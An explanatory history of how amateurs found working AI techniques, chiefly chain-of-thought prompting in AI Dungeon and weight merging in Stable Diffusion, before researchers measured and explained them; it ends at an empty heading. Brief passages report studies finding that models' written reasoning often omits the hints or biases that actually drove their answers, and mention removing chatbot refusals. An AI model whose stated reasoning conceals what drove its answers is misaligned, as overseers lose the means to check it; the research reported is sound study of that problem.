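# How amateur communities discovered working AI techniques before researchers explained them

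## Who the amateurs were and what it means to explain a technique

Since 2020, people without research jobs have found many of the working methods for getting better results from artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some were playing a text adventure game, and others were making pictures with an image generator or running language models on home computers. They posted their methods on forums and code-sharing sites, often with only a few before-and-after examples as evidence, and other users copied whatever seemed to work. Researchers at universities and companies usually tested the methods later, sometimes years later. They confirmed many of the methods but not all, and sometimes found that a method worked but its inventor's explanation was wrong.

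Most of these methods involve language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and are hard to understand without a rough idea of what such a model computes.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a sequence of words, predicts the next word, and repeats. Meta, which owns Facebook, described the process this way in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), its announcement of a family of models that is important in this history.

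1. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers.
2. The numbers pass through a stack of processing steps, the layers. Each layer mixes information from the different tokens, using arithmetic whose settings are the model's weights, and hands the result to the next layer.
3. From the last layer's output the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "She poured the tea into the", the token "cup" might get 60 percent and "pot" 5 percent.
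4. A sampling rule picks one token, often by a lottery weighted with those probabilities. The program adds the token to the end of the text and starts again from the top.

Training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. For each stretch of training text, the training program checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. Meta's largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters, which for most purposes means weights, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training produces a file of numbers called a checkpoint. No programmer chose those numbers, and nobody can tell everything the model can do just by looking at them. People have to find out by trying things, which is why there was so much left for amateurs to discover.

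Fine-tuning continues a model's training from an existing checkpoint on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into a chatbot, and to make the chatbot decline certain requests. A prompt, the text a user types in, changes no weights, but it can greatly affect the output because the model continues whatever text it gets. The arr.am blog post *GPT-3* (2020), about OpenAI's model of that name, ran four slightly different story prompts five times each to show how much the quality could vary. It concluded that when GPT-3 fails at a task, the failure proves only that this prompt did not work, and the prompt may simply have been badly worded. A success that repeats is better evidence, because it suggests the model has the ability.

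To compare models, or one model before and after some change, people mostly use two kinds of score. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a given text. If the text has N tokens, and the model gave probability p₁ to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the next and so on, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. Perplexity needs no answer key, so anyone who can run the model on a text file can compute it, but it is a poor guide to whether the model can do a particular job. Benchmarks test that with fixed sets of questions that have known answers. A benchmark score depends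 on the prompt as well as the model, so the problem in the arr.am post applies here too.

### How outsiders got hold of the models

What amateurs could discover depended on which parts of a model they could change. With GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, they could change only the prompt. OpenAI kept the weights on its own computers and gradually gave applicants access to the model through an application programming interface (API), a service that receives a prompt over the internet and sends back the model's text.

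People still waiting for OpenAI's approval to use GPT-3 reached it through AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Nick Walton had built the first version at a student hackathon. In a mid-2020 post, AI Dungeon announced the "Dragon" upgrade, which let paying players use a GPT-3 based model. It cost $10 a month, according to Publishers Weekly (2020). One person awaiting approval explained on a web page titled *GPT-3* which setting to switch on, and then asked the game for advice about ceramics and art. Other players soon got it to do arithmetic.

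They could not see the settings of the model they were using. On August 2, 2020, Walton, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), warned that the game was a poor test of GPT-3's general abilities. Walton's company, Latitude, had fine-tuned the model on text adventures, disabled certain tokens, and fed it only about the last 1,000 tokens of the story. To stop people using the game as a back door to the API, Latitude also had the older and much weaker GPT-2 write the first passage after any custom prompt, so players who tried to test GPT-3 by pasting in a question got their first reply from GPT-2.

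Stability AI gave users the weights themselves when it released Stable Diffusion to the public on August 22, 2022. This image model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by a text prompt, until a picture remains. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from OpenAI's image generator was that "they released the whole thing." The company's release notice, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, listed a memory requirement of 6.9 gigabytes on a graphics card, which many gaming computers had. The license allowed commercial use. A filter for unwanted images was on by default, but according to the notice, users could readily adjust it.

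Language models followed half a year later, partly by accident. Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and planned to approve researchers case by case under a noncommercial license. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) reported that on March 3 somebody posted a torrent, a file for downloading the model peer to peer, on the anonymous message board 4chan. By March 8, Fortune (2023) was reporting a heated argument over open and closed AI research. In June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal told Meta that it "should have known" the model would spread. Their letter, in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), also pointed out that a company can update or restrict a model on its own servers but cannot recall a file once it has been released.

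AI Dungeon players could only type text, while someone with the LLaMA file could average its weights with another model's, store them at lower precision, train away the refusals of a later chatbot version, or copy layers and run them twice. The program llama.cpp, released that March, let people do much of their experimenting on ordinary computers.

### Who counts as an amateur

In these cases, an amateur is someone, with or without professional training, who worked on AI models outside the research staff of a university or AI laboratory and was not paid for that work. Several of these amateurs wrote software or did science in other fields for a living, and a few later co-wrote research papers, including one who had posted on Reddit about lengthening a model's context window, the longest text it can take into account at once.

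The line between amateur and professional is blurry in practice. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, the Reddit forum where much of this activity took place, using 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. It describes a mix of casual users, enthusiasts and people from industry. Many members sold custom models or installation work to businesses. Because the same person could do both amateur and paid work, the definition depends on the work rather than the person's job title. Walton, for example, was an amateur at the hackathon and a company founder by the time the GPT-3 version came out.

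This also happens outside AI. The economist Eric von Hippel has argued for decades that users of a product often invent before its manufacturers do, and that most of the inventing comes from "lead users", people who run into a need before the rest of the market and stand to gain a lot from meeting it. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) includes a story from a windsurfer who kept hurting their feet and legs in jumps, remembered an experimental board with footstraps, and tried jumping with it. Within a day or two, the other sailors in the group were doing the same.

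Hienerth, von Hippel and Jensen (2011), in *User community vs. producer innovation development efficiency*, searched more than 50 years of whitewater kayaking magazines for equipment innovations and had four experts correct the list. The final list had 108 important innovations, of which users had made 94, or 87 percent. Users made all 50 of those from 1955 to 1973, but manufacturers made all four from 2000 on. Much like the definition of an amateur above, the study credited an innovation to the manufacturer if the firm had paid the user for help. Amateurs and professionals were hard to separate here too, since many of the early kayak inventors were engineers or other specialists. When 201 innovating kayakers were asked to divide 100 points among their motives, they gave 61 to using the innovation themselves and 1 to profit.

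Lee and colleagues make the connection to von Hippel's work on open source software, where users can innovate without a central producer if they have their own problems to solve, reveal their solutions freely, and can copy them cheaply. The forum fits that description fairly well. But its members alter models that companies release, whereas kayakers in the 1960s could build an entire boat from fiberglass in a garage. When manufacturers moved to molded plastic in the 1970s, users found the new hulls very hard to modify, and a smaller share of them innovated. AI amateurs have been in the position of those later kayakers from the start. One forum member told others that creating a good model was no longer possible in a garage or a small university lab. The dates of the companies' releases therefore largely determine when amateurs make their discoveries.

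### Use, measurement and explanation

For any technique that spreads this way, three dates are worth distinguishing. First use is the date somebody first showed publicly that the technique worked. First measurement is the date somebody first compared results with and without the technique while holding everything else fixed. First explanation is the date somebody first gave a reason it works and tested that reason.

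Amateurs did some of the measuring themselves. Lee and colleagues found users sharing compressed models with no standard evaluation of how much the compression had degraded them. Other users then pooled test results for versions at 8, 6, 5 and 4 bits per weight. Tests on one model may not show that a technique works in general. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) distinguishes results reproducibility, which means that an independent rerun gives similar numbers, from inferential reproducibility, which means that the broader conclusion survives a change of setup. A trick might improve one 7-billion-parameter model on every rerun and do nothing for another.

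It is even easier to go wrong with explanations, as the kayak study shows. Hienerth and colleagues estimated that users spent about a third as much as manufacturers per important innovation, after counting overheads for firms and discounting enjoyment for hobbyists. They suggested a cause they call efficiencies of scope, meaning that thousands of people with different skills will between them spot solutions that a small development team misses. That is plausible, but they also point out that users came early, when the easy inventions were still available, which would produce a gap in the same direction. In the one period when both groups were inventing, their direct costs per innovation were about equal. The researchers say outright that they lacked the data to test their idea about scope, and they don't treat it as an established explanation.

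Professional AI researchers have argued publicly about the same gap in their own work. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, then at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, for an old paper he wrote with Ben Recht. "Machine learning has become alchemy," he told the audience, as Synced (2017) reported. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarized his complaint as being that the field relied on more and more tricks that work well in practice but are very poorly understood by researchers.

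Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun argued that working devices have almost always come before their theory: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the airplane before aerodynamics. In LeCun's view, theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only after they become useful. LeCun also thought the alchemy charge was dangerous, because researchers had once dropped neural networks, the technology behind all these models, for more than ten years. The networks worked, but researchers dropped them because the mathematics offered no guarantees.

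That last point is strong, and the amateur record supports LeCun on the order of events, since people repeatedly used techniques before anyone explained them. The list of inventions is weaker support than it looks, because it contains only things that worked. Alchemists also had working recipes, but they had a great many useless ones too, and no reliable way to tell them apart. François Chollet, then at Google, described something similar among professionals in a 2018 *Science* news article that MindBlog (2018) reposted. Chollet said researchers were relying on "folklore and magic spells" and adopting pet settings without knowing why one was better than another.

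The remedies Rahimi proposed in that article require much less theory than LeCun's reply might suggest. One is the ablation study, in which researchers remove the parts of a method one at a time to see what each contributes. Another is to break results down by area, in case a gain in one hides a loss in another. A patient hobbyist with a model's weights could do both without proving a theorem.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about explaining deep learning, but they write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers still train neural networks with methods found largely by trial and error. They blame complexity rather than secrecy, since an experimenter can record every weight and intermediate number in a network. They want a theory to make quantitative predictions that an experiment could prove false. Explaining a single community trick requires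 less. If a proposed cause is right, blocking it should remove the trick's benefit, and producing it another way should restore the benefit.

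## Step-by-step prompting in a text game, 2020 to 2022

GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic when it came out. In the paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that it got 29 percent of two-digit multiplications right, and 21 percent of problems like 9 × (7 + 5). Within two months, people playing AI Dungeon had found a way around this by asking a character in the story to work through the problem one step at a time.

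### Arithmetic with the Wise Wolf

The players posted on /vg/, 4chan's board for video games. The best-known exchange used the character Holo, a wolf goddess from the anime series *Spice and Wolf*. Another player used Lilly, from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen lists both exchanges in the *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a long chronological reading list. In *NN Inner Monologue*, Gwern recounts that the model failed most simple multiplication problems when players asked for the answer directly, but they could get it to solve them through a fictional dialogue.

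If the player asks just for the product of 83 and 42, the model has to begin with the first digit of 3,486 before it has written any working. If Holo first says that 83 × 40 is 3,320 and 83 × 2 is 166, the model only has to add two numbers that are already in the text.

On July 17, 2020, a Twitter user called kleptid posted similar experiments, including one in which GPT-3 ran through candidate answers and checked each of them, like a loop in a computer program. In *You Can Probably Amplify GPT3Directly* (2020), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Zachary Robertson described a more ambitious attempt to get the game to add up a list of numbers by recursion, which means handling one item and then applying the same procedure to the rest. Robertson asked the model how to do this in two steps. It got its explanation of the first step wrong, then recovered after some prompting. Robertson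 then ran two games side by side, one to pick out the first number and the other to keep the running total. Large additions still went wrong, and a full run took two "re-rolls", in which the player discards a reply and asks for another.

It was unclear how much of this came from the model and how much from Robertson. A reader who pasted in the same opening question got a muddled answer and could not reproduce anything as impressive. Robertson replied that the reader might have given up too quickly, since a player can keep teaching the model. Players can do that, but a player who keeps correcting the model until the answer is right has supplied part of the answer. Another reader predicted that people would mostly share the transcripts in which the human's contribution was hardest to spot.

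Walton, posting as nickwalton00, told users that "basically the entire game" ran on GPT-3 apart from the first reply to a custom prompt, so the arithmetic did come from the new model. But Latitude's fine-tuning had probably made the model worse at arithmetic. According to Gwern's page on GPT-3, the researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had used AI Dungeon to collect questions that the model got wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay put those questions to GPT-3 directly, it got half of them right.

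Some users went on to propose general rules. In *How far away is this from being implementable?*, the user oceaninthemiddleofanisland recommended splitting a problem into smaller steps, making the model plan before it writes, and simulating several people who criticize one another. The user's reason for simulating several people was that a single simulated speaker tends to stay consistent with what it has already said, so one early mistake spoils everything after it, whereas a second speaker can object. The same user also described several failed attempts to make GPT-3 rhyme, such as splitting words into syllables and reminding it of the end word, which is useful because people sharing tricks tend to leave out their failures.

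*How to dramatically improve the reasoning ability of GPT-3*, a blog post about asking for a reason before an answer, offers weaker evidence. In one test, GPT-3 judged whether various products would suit startups. For a suite of legal compliance tools, it wrote that startups are small and have no legal department, then gave "No" a probability of 88 percent. The blogger tried another example to see whether this was a fluke.

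Volunteers at EleutherAI, a research collective that began on the chat service Discord, eventually ran a proper comparison. They gave GPT-3 nested arithmetic expressions and had it either answer immediately or solve them piece by piece. With one level of nesting, EleutherAI's *factored cognition* reported 15 percent accuracy for immediate answers and 66 percent for step-by-step solutions. With three levels, the scores were under 2 percent and 17 percent.

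### Getting the dates right

Retellings of this story often give the wrong year. TensorFeed's *4chan discovered chain of thought* dates the players' discovery to 2022 and Google's paper on the technique to January 2024, both two years late. In July 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* described the method as "half-discovered, half-devised in 2022", which matches the dates of the best-known academic papers but leaves out the game.

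The original posts make the order fairly clear. Gwern's directory lists the 4chan threads first, then kleptid's tweets of July 17, 2020, then Robertson's post, so people were using the technique by July 2020 at the latest. By February 2021 the experiments had reached the research literature. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), Reynolds and McDonell credited both Robertson and kleptid, and said that work on prompts was too scattered for them to compile all of it.

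### From written-out solutions to chain of thought

Researchers had models write out their working before GPT-3. Wang Ling and colleagues, in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), collected about 100,000 algebra questions with solutions in ordinary English and trained a model to generate such solutions on the way to an answer. In October 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems with written solutions, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Both groups trained their models to produce the steps, whereas the players had shown that a large enough general-purpose model would produce them without such training if the prompt set up the right kind of text.

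In *Show Your Work* (November 2021), Maxwell Nye and colleagues at Google measured the effect by having models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". To evaluate a polynomial, for example, the model wrote down the value of each term before adding them. The scratchpad helped both when the prompt contained only a few worked examples and when the researchers fine-tuned the model on such examples.

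Jason Wei and colleagues, also at Google, gave the method its lasting name in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022). For most of the word problems, their prompt had eight example questions, each followed by a short written solution and the answer. The control prompt left out the solutions. Four months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the method also worked without examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, then fed the question and reasoning back with a request for the final answer.

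These are the percentages of correct answers in the main comparisons. MultiArith is an easier set of word problems.

| Source | Model | Test | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | GPT-3 | Arithmetic, two levels of nesting | 4.4 | 39.5 |
| Nye and colleagues | Google model, examples in prompt | Polynomials | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| Nye and colleagues | Google model, fine-tuned | Polynomials | 31.8 | 50.7 |
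| Wei and colleagues | LaMDA, 137 billion parameters | GSM8K | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-3 | GSM8K | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Wei and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion parameters | GSM8K | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Kojima and colleagues | GPT-3, later version | MultiArith | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| Kojima and colleagues | GPT-3, later version | GSM8K | 10.4 | 40.7 |

The papers also included controls. In one, Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra text helped only by giving the model more computation before the answer. They had LaMDA print a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, and it scored 6.4 percent on GSM8K, no better than with no steps. In another, LaMDA gave the answer before the reasoning and scored 6.1 percent. So the steps had to have some content and come before the answer.

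Kojima and colleagues tried other phrases in the same position. With "Abrakadabra!", the model scored 15.5 percent on MultiArith, slightly lower than with no phrase. With "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which they took from Reynolds and McDonell, it scored 72.2 percent.

The papers also found limits that no one could have seen from a few good transcripts. In Wei's tests, models under about 10 billion parameters wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than when they answered directly. That threshold turned out to depend on training. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released reasoning models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, which it had fine-tuned on solutions from a much larger model. A second limit, on subject matter, has held up better. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), by Zayne Sprague and colleagues, reviewed over 100 papers and ran 14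 models on 20 sets of questions. It found that step-by-step prompting helped a lot with math and formal logic, but not much with anything else.

### Why writing the steps helps

Gwern's explanation starts with how errors compound. Suppose a problem takes n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is pⁿ. At 90 percent accuracy per step, the model would solve a five-step problem about 59 percent of the time and a twenty-step problem about 12 percent of the time. At 99 percent accuracy, those figures rise to about 95 and 82 percent.

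A prompt that splits a task into steps the model will rarely get wrong can therefore improve results a lot. Gwern guessed that getting the same gain with plain prompts might require scaling up the model more than tenfold. The formula also suggests that small models gained so little from the method because they made too many mistakes on each step.

EleutherAI's figures fit this only roughly. If each level of nesting added one step that succeeded 66 percent of the time, three levels would score about 29 percent, but the measured score was 17 percent. Deeper expressions probably add more than one calculation per level, and errors may not be independent.

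The other part of the explanation is depth, because a layer can only use what earlier layers have already computed. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it gets 96 rounds of computation in a row before choosing the next token, however long the problem is. Once it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input, and the model starts again from the first layer with part of the work done. Gwern described the output text as working memory for a network that otherwise has none.

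Theorists later made this precise. A person following a long list of instructions for rearranging five cups can track them by writing out the new order after each instruction. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, can do the same with a fixed number of layers, because each line depends only on the previous line and the next instruction. Without these intermediate lines, transformers of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a shallow but wide enough circuit can solve. Tracking the cups is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹. If the two classes differ, as complexity theorists generally assume, no such transformer of reasonable width can track the cups through lists of every length without writing the intermediate lines.

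Guhao Feng and colleagues, in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), proved results of this kind for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), studied how many written steps are necessary. The steps add little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but if it can grow as any polynomial of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), showed that T steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T logic gates. They also trained small transformers on problems such as the cups. Shallow ones did badly without written steps and far better with them,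 which fits the explanation.

Multiplying two numbers is in TC⁰, however, so a fixed-depth network could in principle do the players' arithmetic in a single pass, but GPT-3 had not learned how. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai et al., 2025) traces such failures to ordinary training, which doesn't find the links between distant digits that the task requires. The likelier explanation for Holo's arithmetic is that the model had learned to do the small steps reliably but had hardly learned to do the whole calculation at once. The theorems matter more for long problems in which each step depends on the last.

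### Models trained to write the steps

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards successful outputs, in this case largely correct solutions, and adjusts the weights to make similar outputs more likely. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a US high school math competition, compared with 12 percent for its earlier model GPT-4o. Other companies soon followed. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in one attempt.

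Telling these models to think step by step improves their answers little, if at all. Lennart Meincke and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested the instruction in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), using graduate-level science questions and asking each one 25 times. Some models without reasoning training still gained more than 10 percentage points. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, gained about 3 points, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost about 3. The instruction also made the reasoning models take 20 to 80 percent longer to answer.

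The steps still matter, but asking for them adds little because the models now write them by default. The weakness that Sprague and colleagues found also remains, since training by reward works best where a program can check the answer, which again favors math and code.

### Whether the steps show the computation

Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct solutions and found sound reasoning in all but two. Even when the reasoning was sound, the plain-language steps may not have been a record of how the model got its answer.

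Miles Turpin and colleagues tested for such a difference in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They rearranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct choice was always (A). On the next question, the models often picked (A) even when it was wrong. When a prompt instead suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell by about 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning justified the wrong answers on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion. Models trained to reason did somewhat better in a similar test by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint in the prompt changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

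Some of the text may not be useful. In a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, described in Quanta Magazine, 30 to 60 percent of the steps that open reasoning models wrote had minimal causal effect on their answers to math questions. That year, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati suspects that the text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, by adding words to the context that make a good answer easier to retrieve.

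Wei's dots didn't help in 2022, but in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, Merrill and Samuel Bowman got dots to work by training small models specifically to use them. Dots give the network more room to compute in parallel, but they can't carry a result from one step to the next, so by the theory above they should not help with a problem like the five cups. On that kind of problem, at least, the written steps have to carry information, though a human reader might not interpret it correctly.

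Most of this evidence comes from small or open models, and the researchers Quanta interviewed acknowledged that it may not apply to the best models. This is hard to check because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do part of its reasoning outside the written sequence.

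### The claim that players invented AI reasoning

In April 2026, The Atlantic published an article by Alex Reisner headlined "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning". The players have a good case for being first, since they were using step-by-step prompting in public eighteen months before Wei's paper. During that time, anyone who tested GPT-3 with direct questions would have underrated it. Gwern goes further and says the technique was repeatedly rediscovered, first by EleutherAI and then by several academic groups.

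One argument against crediting the game is that almost anyone would try step-by-step prompting on a math problem. Teachers have always told students to show their work, Ling's group had trained a model to do it in 2017, and people at the AI companies may well have discussed the idea without publishing it. Wei and colleagues presented their method as a combination of written solutions in Ling's style and GPT-3's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, neither of which came from the game.

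The players' influence is clearest in Kojima's paper. Reynolds and McDonell credited kleptid and Robertson, and Kojima's group tested a sentence from Reynolds and McDonell against its own. The connection is real but slight. It would be fairer to say that the players discovered a prompting technique than that they invented AI reasoning. They were the first known to show in public that GPT-3 could do much better at arithmetic if it wrote out the steps. They could change only the prompt, so they could not have built o1, which required changing a model's weights.

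## Merging models by adding and subtracting weights, 2022 to 2026

Stable Diffusion's users could do more than AI Dungeon's players because they had the model's weights. Five weeks after the model's public release in August 2022, some of them were combining two versions of it by doing arithmetic on the weights, without further training, which they called merging. The two models need the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers, so that every weight in one file has a counterpart in the other. An ordinary home computer can run the merging program, which goes through both files weight by weight.

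### The checkpoint merger

Many people ran Stable Diffusion through a free browser interface from the pseudonymous developer AUTOMATIC1111. The interface gained a "Checkpoint Merger" tab when AUTOMATIC1111 accepted code from William Moorehouse in *Merge pull request #1066 from moorehousew/master*. The file list in *Stable Diffusion web UI (with a DirectML patch)* (2022), a copy of the project, dates that code to September 25, 2022. Two days later, another contributor replaced the text boxes for model names with drop-down lists.

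The main option was a weighted sum. For each weight, the program took the number A from the first model and B from the second and computed

A × (1 − M) + B × M

where M is a setting between 0 and 1. At the default of 0.3, the result was 70 percent of A plus 30 percent of B. A comment in the code pointed to Wikipedia's article on linear interpolation and cited no research.

Another option, "Sigmoid", came from Moorehouse's *Added smoothstep interpolation to checkpoint merging* and replaced the slider value M with M² × (3 − 2M). This turns 0.3 into 0.216, so it produces the same model as a weighted sum with the slider at 0.216. Users who thought Sigmoid was a different merging method were using a weighted sum with a rescaled slider.

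The more original option, "Add difference", involved a third model, C:

A + M × (B − C)

The option to merge three checkpoints arrived by mid-October 2022. The feature list in *Stable Diffusion web UI* (2022) still mentioned merging two checkpoints on October 16, but a copy dated October 18 has the words "up to 3 checkpoints". Feature lists often lag behind the code, so the option may be slightly older. The code in *Merge branch 'AUTOMATIC1111:master' into master* awkwardly used 1 − M in place of M in the formula and labeled the slider "1 − M". AUTOMATIC later used the simpler form in *allow baking in VAE in checkpoint merger tab*.

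The best-known use was for inpainting, which means repainting a selected part of a picture to fit the rest. The company Runway had made a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for this, and the interface supported it from October 21. But people wanted to inpaint in the style of their own fine-tuned models. The recipe in *How to make your own Inpainting model* (2023), a page of the project's wiki, sets A to Runway's inpainting model, B to the user's own model, C to ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5, and M to 1.

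Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the ordinary model, 0.62 in the inpainting model and 0.45 in the user's model. Inpainting training raised it by 0.12, and the user's training lowered it by 0.05. The recipe gives

0.62 + 1 × (0.45 − 0.50) = 0.57

which is the original 0.50 with both changes applied in full. An equal weighted sum of the two fine-tunes would give 0.535, with only half of each change. This is why subtracting C matters: without it, a merge can only trade one model's training off against the other's.

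People were using the idea within days. ntrpnr (2022) posted a script, *Merge inpainting model (theta_0) with non-inpainting model (theta_1)*, last updated on October 27, to merge models whose first layers differ in size. An inpainting model's first layer has more weights than an ordinary model's because it also takes the mask as input. The script merged only three of the four input channels that the models share in that layer, probably because of a counting error, and left the rest unchanged.

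According to the wiki page, the recipe works because A + (B − C) equals (A − C) + B, which amounts to taking "inpainting logic and nothing more" and adding it to the user's model. The algebra is right, but it doesn't explain why a neural network should still work after the merge, since the two sets of changes could easily have interfered with each other.

### Task arithmetic and the older history of averaging

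In December 2022, about seven weeks after that change to the feature list, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues published *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They defined a task vector as a fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights, and showed that people could edit models by adding and subtracting such vectors. In Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, the general formula is

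merged model = W₀ + λ × (α₁ΔW₁ + α₂ΔW₂ + …)

where W₀ is the base, each ΔW is a task vector, and the α's and λ set how strongly to apply them. With C as the base and two fine-tunes A and B, applying A's vector in full and B's at strength M gives C + (A − C) + M(B − C). The C's cancel, leaving A + M(B − C), which is add difference.

The hobbyists had before-and-after pictures, and Ilharco's group contributed measurements and several new uses. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic text and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, with little increase in perplexity. They also added the vectors of eight image classification tasks to one model, which kept about 91 percent of the accuracy of eight separately fine-tuned models.

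Researchers were merging models before hobbyists took it up. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (September 2021), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, the same operation as the interface's weighted sum. In November 2021 Michael Matena and Colin Raffel published a refinement called Fisher merging, which estimates how much each model's predictions depend on each weight and counts the more dependent model's value more heavily in the average. *Model soups*, published by Wortsman's group in March 2022, fine-tuned one model many times with different training settings and averaged the good versions instead of keeping only the best. The result set a record on ImageNet, a standard image recognition test.

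Averaging weights from a single training run is even older. In an early 2024 article for the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert and Jacob Morrison traced it to statistics papers from 1988 and 1992, and its modern form to a 2018 paper on stochastic weight averaging.

Researchers led by at least a year on averaging weights. Hobbyists published first on adding a difference, but only by a small margin. Ilharco had already co-written a paper on interpolating weights in August 2022, and research papers usually take months, so the research group may well have been working on task vectors by October. Each side seems to have developed its methods without needing the other's results.

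### Merging language models

After Meta's Llama models spread in 2023, people began merging text models too. Lambert and Morrison describe merging as especially useful to people without much computing power. They also quote a Reddit user who said of the image-model community, "People do model merges because it's easy."

One of the best-known early results was MythoMax, a model for storytelling and role-play that a hobbyist called Gryphe released in August 2023. Its ancestors included Hermes, Chronos, Airoboros and Huginn. Gryphe used a different mixing ratio for each of its 363 blocks of weights, hoping to combine one parent model's ability to interpret prompts with another's writing ability. This relied on a guess about what different parts of the network do, and the model's popularity did not show whether the guess was right.

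In 2023, the software engineer Charles Goddard wrote mergekit, a program that collected the various merging methods and could run them without a powerful graphics card. It can also stack layers from different models, a separate technique that produced Goliath-120B. Goddard later joined the company Arcee AI, which took over the project, and the 2024 paper about mergekit carries the company's name. Researchers, including Hitit and colleagues, now use mergekit to test merging.

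Prateek Yadav and colleagues addressed a weakness of simple addition in *TIES-Merging* (June 2023). When several fine-tunes push a weight in different directions, they partly cancel one another. TIES has three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each fine-tune, keep only the largest changes and reset the rest to zero.
2. **Choose a sign.** For each weight, see whether the remaining changes are mostly upward or downward, counting bigger changes for more.
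3. **Merge.** Average only the changes that go in the chosen direction.

If three fine-tunes change a weight by +0.12, −0.05 and +0.01, plain averaging gives a change of about +0.03. TIES would probably trim the +0.01 because it is small, discard the −0.05 because its sign conflicts with the larger +0.12, and apply +0.12.

AI companies merge models too. Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) describes averaging models from runs with different data or settings, and Cohere used merging to build its Command A model (2025). Their use of merging owes at least as much to model soups as to hobbyists. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, borrowed more clearly from the hobbyists. In 2024 it used an automated search to find good ways to merge public models, and combined a Japanese language model with two English math models. The merged model scored 52 percent on a set of Japanese math problems, compared with 30 percent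 for the best of the original three.

### Why merged models work at all

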